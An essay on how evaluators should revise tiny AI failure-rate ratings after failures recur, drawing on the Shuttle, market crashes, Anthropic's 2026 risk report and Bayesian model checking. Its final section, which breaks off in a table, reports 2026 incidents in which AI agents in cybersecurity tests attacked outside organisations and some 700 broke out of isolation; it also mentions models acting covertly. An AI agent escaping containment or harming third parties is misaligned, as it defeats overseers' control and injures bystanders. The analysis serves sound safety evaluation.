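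Ord and colleagues think the chance of a flaw in the reasoning is higher than 1 in 1,000. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all papers got as much scrutiny as those in top journals. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors. These comparisons are loose, because many errors don't change a paper's conclusion and a safety assessment may get more or less checking than a typical paper.

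Mistakes can occur in the background theory, the model or the calculation. Lord Kelvin put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another used metric.

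The more steps an argument has, the more likely it is to contain a mistake. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, began work, physicists calculated that its chance of producing a dangerous form of matter was below two in a billion per year. Their argument had around 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3%, more than a million times the risk they had calculated. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument. The physicists had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would have been there to observe it. The corrected analysis put the risk even lower, below one in a trillion per year, so a reassuring conclusion can be right even when the argument for it is flawed.

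The formula also applies to failure rates. Suppose the assistant's evaluators think there is a 1% chance that their argument is flawed, and would expect a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 if it is. They should then expect two failures per million uses instead of one. Two failures in the first 10,000 uses would favour the higher rate by a Bayes factor of about 3,700, raising the chance that the argument was flawed from 1% to 97%. Somebody would still have to go through the argument to find out what kind of mistake the evaluators had made, since a badly fitted tail could also produce a rate of 1 in 10,000.

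### The Space Shuttle

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman examined the reasoning behind NASA's risk estimates after the shuttle Challenger and its crew were lost in January 1986. Managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one.

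A second shuttle, Columbia, broke up in 2003, and NASA retired the fleet in 2011 after 135 flights. If the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight is p, and p is very small, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights is roughly 9,045 × p², where 9,045 is the number of pairs of flights.

| Record | Chance at 1 in 100,000 | Chance at 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more losses in 135 flights | about 1 in 1.1 million | 39% |
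| One or more losses in the 110 flights after Challenger | about 1 in 900 | 67% |

The second row is the fairer test, because Challenger was the reason people examined the managers' figure. The results in that row still count heavily against the figure, even though NASA had redesigned parts of the shuttle in the meantime. The record is too short to confirm the engineers' figure precisely, since it would also fit a rate of 1 in 50 or 1 in 200.

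The managers' reasoning was open to criticism before either accident. A NASA safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature designs and that careful selection and inspection might bring it below 1 in 100. NASA officials set the flight record aside because the rockets had carried no crew. They wrote that with a crew aboard, the probability of success "is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

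Officials also took warning signs as reassurance. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded a rubber seal in one of the boosters to a depth of one third of its radius. In an experiment, a seal had failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that engineers had not designed the seals to erode at all, and that nobody understood why the damage varied from flight to flight. The erosion had already disproved one premise of the safety argument, even though the shuttle returned safely.

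NASA's managers again estimated the main engines' risk of failure at 1 in 100,000, while the manufacturer's engineers estimated 1 in 10,000, NASA's own engineers 1 in 300, and an independent consultant 1 or 2 in 100. At most one of these estimates could be about right, so anyone who knew all four had good reason to doubt the argument behind each. Suppose such a person still gave the managers' argument about the whole shuttle a 90% chance of being sound, and used the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 in case it wasn't. The formula then gives a risk of about 1 in 1,000 per flight, a hundred times the managers' figure.

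### Market moves of 25 standard deviations

In August 2007 David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, explained heavy losses at one of the bank's funds by saying that the bank had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Commentators took this to mean an event expected once in 100,000 years. In *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated how rare such moves would be if daily losses followed a bell curve. (Sigma is the symbol for a standard deviation.) The table compares some of their results with those for a heavier-tailed curve, Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to have the same standard deviation. Both columns assume 250 trading days a year.

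| Size of the daily loss | Expected frequency, bell curve | Expected frequency, heavier tail |
|---|---|---|
| 5 standard deviations | once in 14,000 years | once in 2.5 years |
| 10 standard deviations | once in 5 × 10²⁰ years | once in 19 years |
| 25 standard deviations | once in 10¹³⁵ years | once in 300 years |

Dowd and colleagues concluded that the banks were either incredibly unlucky or incompetent. They dismissed heavier tails in a footnote, arguing that moving the decimal point a hundred places would make no practical difference. The heavier tail in the table moves it more than 130 places, so a virtually impossible day becomes one that a bank might see once in a few centuries.

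Viniar described several such days in a row, which counts against the heavier-tailed model too. If each day's loss were independent of the last, that model would predict two such days in a row only about once in 22 million years. Large market moves may cluster, or the bank may have measured its standard deviation in a calm period. If the true standard deviation had grown tenfold, each of those days would have been a 2.5-sigma day, which even the bell curve predicts more than once a year.

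Dowd and colleagues also made a mistake in calculating the chance of 25-sigma losses on two consecutive days. Their table correctly gives the daily probability as a percentage, but they dropped the percentage sign in the calculation, so their answer is 10,000 times too high. This doesn't affect their conclusion, because the correct probability is even smaller.

When the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management collapsed in 1998, at least two of its partners blamed a "10 sigma" event. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), the former trader Nassim Taleb compares this to measuring a table with a ruler of doubtful accuracy, where you may learn more about the ruler than the table from a strange result. A 10-sigma loss is about 3 × 10¹⁹ times more probable under the heavier-tailed of the two curves above than under the bell curve. Someone who had favoured the bell curve at a billion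 to one should therefore favour the heavier tail at more than 25 billion to one after a single day with such a loss.

Refitting the bell curve to include the bad days would not have solved the problem. *Evaluating probabilities without model risk* (2025) fits one to about 2,000 daily returns of the Dow Jones index from 2015 to 2022, a period that includes the crash of March 2020. The fitted standard deviation is 1.187%, so a 15% fall in one day would still be nearly 13 standard deviations, which is too rare under a bell curve to expect even once in the age of the universe.

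### A false premise in Anthropic's ratings

AI developers' risk ratings depend on premises about safeguards as well as on statistics. One such premise was false during an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers, which the company disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. Anthropic had listed such classifiers among its protections in the February report, but it now says, according to The Next Web, that it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface" at the time. Even if the February argument was valid, it started from an incomplete list of the places where the protections had to work.

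Anthropic drew the inference that Ord and colleagues recommend and raised its estimate of P(not A). It thought the gap itself was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, but wrote that the discovery pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

Anthropic similarly raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low", and later attributed the change to "increased uncertainty" after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) describes this as a precautionary step that the company's formal reasoning did not require. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi considers it the least that Anthropic should have done, because doubt about the reasoning would justify "low" even for someone who accepted nearly all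 of its claims. If the formula is right, thezvi's view is the stronger one. A rating is meant to describe the risk itself, which is higher than the argument implies whenever the argument might be wrong. Nobody can check how much higher the risk is without numbers for the two grades.

Anthropic gave numbers for one catastrophe, an attack with a new kind of biological weapon. According to thezvi, it put the chance that a given well-resourced group would attempt to develop one at 1% to 10%, the chance of success at 1% to 10%, and the chance that somebody would then use or accidentally release the weapon at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. With ten groups, the range would be about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the range thezvi reports. This wide range allows for uncertainty about the three numbers but not for a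 mistake in how they fit together, such as overlooking that a group might try repeatedly. Thezvi also thinks several of the numbers are too low given the historical record.

Outside reviewers can sometimes judge how well supported a premise is. In February, Anthropic based its rating for automated research on the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the models, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The staff may have been right, but someone who doubts the survey has little other evidence for the rating.

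### A guess inside the formula

Critics can object that this argument replaces a calculated number with an invented one. Nobody can calculate how likely a catastrophe is if the argument against it is flawed, because an argument can be flawed in countless ways. The table keeps the published estimate at one in a billion and the chance of a flaw at 1 in 1,000, and varies only the guessed probability of a catastrophe given a flaw.

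| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall probability |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

The answer varies by a factor of 100,000, so the one-in-a-million figure is only an illustration. Ord and colleagues concede that people have very little idea what value to use for the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. They suggest asking instead how low it would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. Their example is the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, which some people feared might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running it. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the overall probability of disaster would have to stay below 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the chance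 of a flaw in the safety argument was only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. Anyone relying on that argument alone to defend the experiment would need a reason to believe the chance was that low.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares the Challenger decision with decisions about AI, defends using such rough numbers. Probabilities in risk management are often imprecise and contested, and people making decisions have nothing better to work with.

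Evaluators can often estimate a failure rate without simply guessing, because some evidence does not depend on the disputed argument. If the tests resembled real use, the assistant's 3,000 clean trials still make a failure rate much above 1 in 1,000 unlikely, even if the reasoning behind the one-per-million figure was bad. Feynman had a similar starting point in the record of unmanned rockets.

### Whether the argument inflates every small probability

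A broader complaint is that no probability can stay small if readers must always allow for possible mistakes. Someone who assumes that every argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of following if it is, will never put any risk below one in a million, even the risk that dropping a pencil causes a disaster. Evaluators who did this would give the same rating to dangerous and harmless systems.

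Ord and colleagues answer that nobody knows of a way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. That is a good reason to keep dropping pencils, but it doesn't change the probability of disaster. Evaluators would do better to estimate both terms separately for each case. People trust very small probabilities for lotteries because the mechanism is simple and a long record of draws agrees with the calculation, but a new AI model has neither a simple mechanism nor a long record.

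Another objection, that doubt about an argument could just as well mean the true risk is lower than the estimate, is correct for an estimate of 10% but not for one in a billion. An estimate that small can fall very little but rise a great deal, so almost any alternative raises the average. The increase matters only when the stakes are high. An extra one-in-a-million chance deserves attention if the outcome is a billion deaths, but not if it is a house fire.

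Ord and colleagues also apply the argument to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take the published estimate of one in a billion at face value. The remaining 10% chance that they are right would still raise the estimate to about one in 10 million, a hundred times the published figure.

### Estimates that survive a failed premise

Some safety arguments still hold if one premise is false. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano made one for the Large Hadron Collider. They first argued that any black hole it produced would decay almost at once. If it didn't decay, it should keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced similar black holes that stopped inside the Earth without harming it. If it didn't keep its charge either, then either it would take longer to consume the planet than the planet will last,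 or black holes produced by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

If three arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, all three fail together only one time in a million. But a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake common to all three would raise that to about 1 in 1,000, and adding a fourth argument with the same weakness would barely reduce it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) quotes a probability of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ that Mangano gave in a talk. Even a well-constructed case cannot justify a number that small, because the chance of a shared mistake is surely larger.

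Anthropic's case on misalignment also consists of several claims, but they are less independent than they look. As thezvi notes, the company acknowledges that if its models could act covertly, many of its other claims would fail. The classifier gap was similar, because the blocking and the logging depended on the same setting. Evidence that did not depend on that setting limited the damage to the rating. Anthropic could still search the stored transcripts, and it argued that serious help with a biological weapon would take weeks of sustained use, whereas most of the conversations were short.

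Deployment can provide this kind of separate support. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", although it found several of the supporting claims weak. METR was more confident because people had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. But that record, like a run of successful shuttle flights, does little to rule out rare failures, or a model that behaves well until circumstances change.

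After a failure recurs, evaluators can list the premises it contradicts and check which of their arguments relied on them. If the assistant's evaluators had two arguments for one per million and the failures undermine only one of those arguments, they might raise the figure and keep the rest of their case. If both arguments relied on the same false premise, the evaluators can no longer support one per million and can claim only the 1 in 1,000 that their trials could show without that premise.

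## Whether Bayesian methods can show that every model considered is wrong

Suppose the hypothetical assistant, rated at one failure per million uses, fails five times in its first million. Its evaluators can raise the rate. They can also question the statistical model behind the rate, which assumes that failures are independent and that conditions stay the same. Raising the rate is almost automatic with Bayes' rule, but statisticians have argued for decades about whether evaluators can also use the rule to question the model.

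### Revising a rate inside a model

Evaluators who are unsure of a failure rate start with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what they believe before seeing the data. A gamma distribution is convenient for rare failures. It gives a rate λ a density proportional to λ^(*a*−1) × e^(−*b*λ) and has mean *a*/*b*. Evaluators can think of this prior as a record of *a* failures in *b* earlier uses. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 1 million, the mean is one failure per million uses, and the prior carries as much weight as data from a million uses.

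If the assistant then fails k times in n uses, the Poisson formula makes the probability of that record proportional to λᵏ × e^(−nλ). Multiplying the two expressions gives another gamma distribution, the posterior, with a + k in place of a and b + n in place of b. For five failures in a million uses, the new mean is

(a + k)/(b + n) = (1 + 5)/(1 million + 1 million) = 3 per million

with a 95% range from about 1.1 to 5.8 per million. More confident evaluators would move less. If their prior had been worth 100 million uses, the mean would have risen only to 1.04 per million.

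The Bayesian update depends only on the number of failures and the number of uses. Five failures give the same estimate, three per million, whether they were spread over a year among five users or all happened on one afternoon after a faulty software update. The calculation does not test whether the failures are independent or the conditions stable.

AI evaluators use the pass-or-fail version of this method. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) gives every test prompt its own failure rate and prior, and chooses which prompt to run next partly by how uncertain each prompt's failure rate still is. This takes fewer samples than testing all prompts equally. But the priors are independent, so a failure on one prompt does not change the estimate for a nearly identical one.

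### What happens when the whole family is wrong

Statisticians call a model misspecified when none of its possible settings describes the process that produced the data. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, worked out what the posterior does then. As data accumulate, it becomes confined to a particular set of settings. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended this kind of result to much larger families of models. In both, the favoured settings are the ones closest to the truth by a measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average penalty for predicting data with the wrong distribution. After n observations, the posterior weight of a setting θ is roughly proportional to

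prior weight × e^(−n(d(θ) − d*))

where d(θ) is the divergence of that setting and d* is the smallest divergence in the family. The posterior thus settles on the least bad member of the family, and it grows more confident as n increases however bad that member is.

Suppose a fault makes the assistant fail in bursts of five, and a burst occurs on average once in 5 million uses. The average rate is one failure per million uses, and the gamma update will eventually converge to it. But a Poisson model with that rate gives wrong results for other quantities.

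| Outcome in a million uses | Poisson model | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| No failures | 37% | 82% |
| Five or more failures | 0.4% | 18% |

More data would make the evaluators more certain of the average but would not correct either error. Five failures in the first million uses would also not be very surprising, even though the published rating was right on average.

### Comparing the rating with a named rival

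Evaluators can go further by writing down a second hypothesis. Take a period of a million uses, and give 99% to "one expected failure per period" and 1% to "ten expected". If the assistant fails five times in a period, the Bayes factor in favour of ten is

(10⁵ × e^(−10)) / (1⁵ × e^(−1)) = 10⁵ × e^(−9) ≈ 12.3

If five failures occur in each of three successive periods, each period multiplies the odds of the rival by 12.3. The rival's probability rises from 1% to about 11%, then 61%, then 95%.

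The evaluators would be right to abandon the original rate of one failure per period, but they should not adopt ten. At ten per period, we would expect 30 failures in three periods, and the chance of seeing 15 or fewer is about 1 in 500. At one per period, the chance of seeing 15 or more is about 1 in 1.5 million. Both rates fit the record badly, and the 95% reflects only that one fits much worse. As data accumulate, belief will move to ten if the true average is above about 3.9 per period and to one if it is below. At the dividing point, the two rates fit equally badly and the odds would swing back and forth forever, the kind of failure to converge that Berk's paper allows for.

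The conclusion also depends on which rival someone thought of. The table repeats the calculation for different rivals, always with a prior probability of 1% for the rival and five failures per period.

| Rival's expected failures per period | Bayes factor per period | After one period | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.8 | 11% | 58% | 94% |
| 5 | 57 | 37% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 12.3 | 11% | 61% | 95% |
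| 15 | 0.63 | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| 20 | 0.018 | 0.02% | 0.0003% | 0.000006% |

Suppose someone considers only two possible failure rates, 1 per period and 20 per period, and then sees the assistant fail five times in each of three consecutive periods. They would become almost certain that the rate is 1 per period.

Vague rivals cause a different problem. Suppose the rival is "some other rate", with every average from 0 to 20 failures per period equally likely. Five failures in one period favour it by a factor of 16. If the range runs from 0 to 1,000 instead, the same five failures count against it by a factor of 3, because the wider range spreads the rival's probability over hundreds of counts that did not occur. Yet with either range, anyone who accepted the rival would estimate about six failures per period. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*,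 give this as a reason to distrust probabilities for whole models, because details of a prior that barely affect an estimate can decide a comparison between models.

Harmless test results are also stronger or weaker evidence against an unsafe model depending on which alternative it is compared with. Kaur compares an unsafe model with one that has half its harm rate, and calculates how many harmless results a regulator needs before the odds on the unsafe model fall by a factor of 100. The regulator needs 915 results if the unsafe model's harm rate is 1 in 100, 9,204 if it is 1 in 1,000, and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000.

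### Predictive checks

A predictive check compares the observed data with data the model would produce, so it can test a model without an alternative model. The statistician George Box argued in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980) that scientists alternate between estimation and criticism, and that a Bayesian model has a separate part for each. He used the posterior for estimation and, for criticism, the prior predictive distribution, which gives the probability of every possible data set before anyone collects one.

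*An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics* (Box, 1982) illustrates the check with ten trials and a prior that puts the success rate near 20% and carries as much weight as 20 earlier trials. Three successes would be unremarkable, since an outcome at least as improbable has a 42% chance, but the corresponding chance for eight successes is only 0.13%. Someone who skipped the check would combine the prior with the eight successes and report a success rate of about 40%, which neither the prior nor the data support, and they could not detect the problem from the posterior alone.

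For the assistant, the gamma prior implies a 1 in 2 chance of no failures in the first million uses, a 1 in 4 chance of one failure, a 1 in 8 chance of two, and so on. The chance of five or more is 1 in 32, or about 3%. The Poisson test gave 0.4% because it assumed a rate of exactly one per million. Box points out that ordinary significance tests are the special case in which the prior has no uncertainty about the rate.

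The evaluators may have no prior that they would defend, and a very vague one makes the prior predictive distribution nearly useless. Donald Rubin proposed in 1984 to use the posterior instead, and Gelman, Meng and Stern (1996), in *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies*, developed the method. It has four steps:

1. Fit the model to the data.
2. Draw a failure rate from the posterior and simulate a new data set of the same size.
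3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. See how often the simulated data are at least as extreme as the real data in some chosen respect.

These checks can be too lenient because they use the same data to fit the model and to test it. After five failures, the posterior estimate of the assistant's failure rate has already moved to three per million, and the model gives a 21% chance of five or more failures in another million uses. With a prior that carried almost no weight, the chance of at least as many failures again would be about 50%, whether the assistant had failed five times or 5,000 times. Gelman and Shalizi acknowledge a long-running dispute about whether the checks have enough power to detect errors.

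Evaluators can avoid much of this by checking a feature that the fitting did not use. They could divide the million uses into ten successive batches of 100,000. If failures are independent and conditions are stable, the chance that all five failures fall in the same batch is 1 in 10,000, whatever the failure rate. So if all five did fall in one batch, revising the rate could not make the model fit. Evaluators would still have to decide separately how small such a probability must be before anyone changes a rating.

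*Accelerated inference for stochastic compartmental models with over-dispersed partial observations* (2025) describes a check of this kind on epidemic models. The real case counts varied far more than counts simulated from a fitted model that allowed too little random variation. The same model had also produced an absurd estimate that each infected person would infect about 8,900 others. A version that allowed more variation produced curves that looked like the real one.

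A model that passes a check may still be wrong in a way nobody examined. For example, three safeguards might each fail half the time and look independent in every pair, yet all three could fail together a quarter of the time, or never. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) shows this problem in AI agents built from several components. It simulated three components and used a fitted model to calculate a lower bound on reliability that should hold 95% of the time. The bound held in 94% to 96% of cases when the model had the right form. Its coverage collapsed when the form was wrong, and no check on single components or pairs could have detected the difference.

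### Overdispersion as a test of independence

The most useful check on a record of repeated failures is often to measure how unevenly they occur. In a Poisson model, the variance of the counts equals their average. Statisticians call counts overdispersed when the variance is clearly larger. The table shows two invented records, each with 20 failures over ten weeks and a million uses per week.

| Record | Failures per week | Average | Variance | Variance divided by average |
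|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 1, 3, 2, 2, 4, 1, 2, 0, 3, 2 | 2 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Clustered | 0, 0, 9, 0, 1, 0, 8, 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 12 | 6 |

The gamma update gives 1.9 failures per million for both records. But if failures were independent and the weekly rate were constant, a record as uneven as the second would occur less than once in 100,000 records.

Overdispersion alone can't show whether the failures share a cause or the failure rate changed from week to week as users' requests changed. Differences in risk between individual queries would not produce overdispersion if every week had the same mix of queries. The test is also weak when there are few failures, so evaluators who have seen only one recurrence can learn little from it. With two failures in ten weeks, even the most uneven record possible, with both in the same week, would occur by chance 1 time in 10.

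Overdispersion is common in tests of AI agents. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) used *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from the UK's AISI, to analyse 11,650 runs by four language models on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI assistants. On most tasks, the models either succeeded on every attempt or failed on every attempt. An ordinary binomial model cannot describe that pattern because it predicts a single cluster of success rates. A beta-binomial model, in which each task has its own success rate, predicted the results better. If every task gave the same result on all ten attempts, evaluators would learn no more about how the models would do on new tasks from ten runs of each task than from one.

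*Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (2026) shows that a richer model can account for the extra variation. Its analysis of how often agents fixed software problems gave each problem its own level of difficulty. A problem one standard deviation easier than average had odds of success at least 11 times higher. Once the model included these difficulty levels, the remaining overdispersion was below 5%. For a recurring AI failure, the equivalent might be a separate rate for each type of task or each test environment.

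### Rivals that nobody has named

Gelman and Shalizi argue that checking a model against data is not part of Bayesian updating. Someone who only updates must assume that one of the models considered is true, but statisticians usually know that none of them is. A failed check lets them reject a model before they have a better one. Physicists, for example, knew that Newtonian physics had serious problems before anyone had relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it.

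In a smaller example from Gelman's own research, he and a colleague were studying how redrawing electoral districts affects the advantage that one party gets from them. They began with the usual model, in which redrawing shifts that advantage by a constant amount, but a graph showed that the model did not fit. Under a new model, the main effect was instead to reduce the advantage, whichever party had it. The first analysis could not have assigned any probability to this result, because nobody had written down the second model.

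Box gave the example of an investigator who compares three models and finds posterior probabilities of 0.1%, 0.1% and 99.8%. If a fourth model, which nobody has considered, is a thousand times more probable than the other three together, the third model's true probability is about 0.1%. The investigator has still ranked the three correctly, but relying on the third model would be a mistake.

Defenders of a fully Bayesian approach reply that anyone who takes unlisted models seriously should give them some probability. They can use a catch-all, which *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* defines as the hypothesis that all the available theories are false. In a discussion reproduced in *The “catch-all” factor* (2015), the statistician George Barnard argued that nobody can list every possible hypothesis. Fellow statistician L. J. Savage replied that adding a "something else" hypothesis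 works as long as people can honestly say it is rather improbable. After an extremely unlikely failure has recurred several times, evaluators may no longer be able to say that honestly.

Evaluators would also need to know how probable the data are if "something else" is true. For example, they might assign a prior probability of 99% to the original hypothesis, "one expected failure per period", and 1% to the catch-all. If the assistant then fails five times in one period, the probability of that count under the original hypothesis is 0.31%.

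| Assumed probability of five failures under the catch-all | Probability of the catch-all afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.03% |
| 1% | 3% |
| 10% | 25% |
| 100% | 77% |

The data don't favour any row over another. The same difficulty arose when evaluators had to guess the risk if a safety argument was flawed. The last row does set an upper limit, since one such period could not raise the probability of a catch-all from 1% to more than 77%. Gelman and Shalizi cite Fitelson and Thomason's *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore* (2008) to show that adding a catch-all may greatly change the other probabilities, so it is not a small technical fix.

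Evaluators who compare only explicit hypotheses can avoid the guess, because the catch-all cancels out of the ratio between them. After three periods, they can say that the record is about 1,900 times as probable under a rate of ten failures per period as under a rate of one. This comparison holds whatever else might be true, but it doesn't give the probability of either hypothesis.

Another approach gives rules for adding hypotheses later. Under the "open-minded Bayesianism" that the philosopher Wenmackers describes, a new hypothesis takes its probability from the catch-all, and the ratios among the old hypotheses stay the same. If evaluators had given 98% to one failure per period, 1% to ten and 1% to the catch-all, they might later give half of the catch-all's 1% to "a faulty tool causes the failures in bursts". The old record can then count as evidence for the new hypothesis. Evaluators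 should be careful here, because a hypothesis invented to fit five failures will naturally fit them, and a sixth failure would be a better test.

Evaluators may be able to base the catch-all's probability on data if they have a long list of incidents. Building on an idea of Alan Turing's, I. J. Good developed a way to estimate the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind. The estimate is the share of incidents whose kind has appeared only once, so if 8 of 40 incidents are one-offs, it is 20%. This figure depends on how people sort the incidents. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) puts two incidents in the same group if one specific mechanism would detect or prevent both. A looser rule would give fewer one-offs and so a lower, more reassuring estimate.

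Critics of model checking also fairly object that a check can show that a model fits badly, but not how much to believe a model that passes. The philosopher Wesley Salmon, in *The Appraisal of Theories*, calls the scheme of deducing predictions and testing them "grossly inadequate" as an account of scientific confirmation. According to *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019), Gelman accepts that this philosophy of statistics is underdeveloped.

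A failed check may also reveal an error too small to matter. Gelman and Shalizi assume that all their models are false and that enough data would expose any of them, so they use checks to learn how a model fails. If an assistant used a billion times failed 10% more often than rated, that would be overwhelming evidence that the rating was not exactly right, but it would hardly affect a decision about release.

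For evaluators facing a recurrence, Gelman and Shalizi have the stronger argument that a badly failed check is reason enough to stop relying on a rating, even if nobody can yet offer a replacement. But a check does not produce a new failure rate. To publish one, evaluators need a model again, and they will probably estimate its rate with Bayes' rule or something close to it.

### Learning more slowly from a doubtful model

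Some statisticians keep a model they suspect is wrong but update it more slowly. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, studied simple regression problems in which the model wrongly assumed that every measurement was equally noisy. As the sample grew, the posterior moved towards ever more complicated models instead of converging on a good one. Their remedy raises the probability of the data to a power η, called the learning rate, before applying Bayes' rule. Setting η to 1 gives the ordinary update, and lower values reduce the influence of the data, which have no effect at η = 0.

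For the assistant's gamma prior, the revised mean becomes

(a + ηk)/(b + ηn)

With η = 0.5, five failures in a million uses raise the estimate to 2.3 per million instead of 3. In the comparison with a rival hypothesis of ten failures per period, three periods with five failures each would raise the rival's probability to about 30% instead of 95%.

Grünwald and van Ommen choose the learning rate η with SafeBayes. For each of several learning rates, SafeBayes goes through the data in order and measures how badly settings drawn from the posterior predict the next observation. It keeps the rate with the smallest total error. A value well below 1 suggests that the model is misspecified, and the test doesn't require a better model for comparison. *Bayesian Latent Space Models for Graphs Are Misspecified* (2026) applied a variant to models of networks and found that the best learning rate was below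 1 for every real network it tried.

A related method compares the ordinary posterior with one designed to predict well. In *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025), the two posteriors were almost identical when the model was right and clearly different when it was wrong. Computing both took about twice as long as computing one.

These methods reduce overconfidence, but they do not add the missing hypothesis. With any fixed learning rate η above zero, the posterior still settles on the least bad model in the family, but more slowly. A record of five failures is also too short to choose η reliably. Slower learning has a drawback in safety work, because it delays the response to a real increase in failures as well as to a misleading cluster.

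### Checks in recent AI evaluations

Bayesian methods of this kind are still unusual in AI evaluation. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* reports that statistical models with separate levels for tasks and groups of tasks are rarely used in practice. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) offers evaluators a toolkit of non-Bayesian methods, although one of the intervals it recommends comes from Bayesian statistics.

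Evaluators who use Bayesian models often compare several and keep the best. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial of whether language models help beginners with laboratory work, chose its main model by how well each candidate predicted held-out results. It then simulated data from that model to estimate the effect of the assistance. Luettgau and colleagues likewise ranked three models by a measure of predictive accuracy. The top-ranked model may still fit badly. *HiBayES* recommends simulating data from the prior to see whether its assumptions are sensible, but it mentions posterior predictive checks only in passing.

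Much of the quality control for Bayesian models concerns computation. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), which models repeated verdicts by AI judges, reports that 181 of 182 fits met its criteria for convergence. This is good evidence that the software computed the intended posterior, but a badly misspecified model can also meet those criteria.

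Sometimes evaluators cannot use the data to check the assumption that matters most. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) estimated how often 20 types of security problem occur, using a model that allows for overdispersion and misclassified reports. For 16 of the types, nobody had measured what share of incidents one part of the search would catch, so the model used an assumed share of roughly 1%. If the true share were 10%, those estimates could be about ten times too high, yet the model might fit the recorded counts equally well with either share.

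*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) ran a posterior predictive check on models of how people and language models play a game. It simulated 2,000 data sets for each group and compared them with the real data on three measures, such as how often players switched their choice. It counted a measure as reproduced if more than 97.5% of the simulations came within 0.05 of the observed value. A tolerance like this keeps evaluators from rejecting a useful model over trivial errors. For a failure rated at one per million, they would have to set the tolerance as a ratio, because a rate 10,000 times too high would still be within 0.05.

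## Whether repeats share one cause: the AI test-environment breaches of 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI disclosed that AI agents had attacked outside people and organisations during cybersecurity tests. These tests typically require an agent to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of data. To measure the most a model can do, evaluators usually switch off the filters that block hacking in its public versions. They rely on the test environment, or on the agent's restraint, to keep the attack inside the exercise.

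| Disclosed | Who ran the tests | When the attacks happened | Size | How the agents reached the internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 21 | OpenAI | July | about 700 agents | They broke out of an isolated environment |
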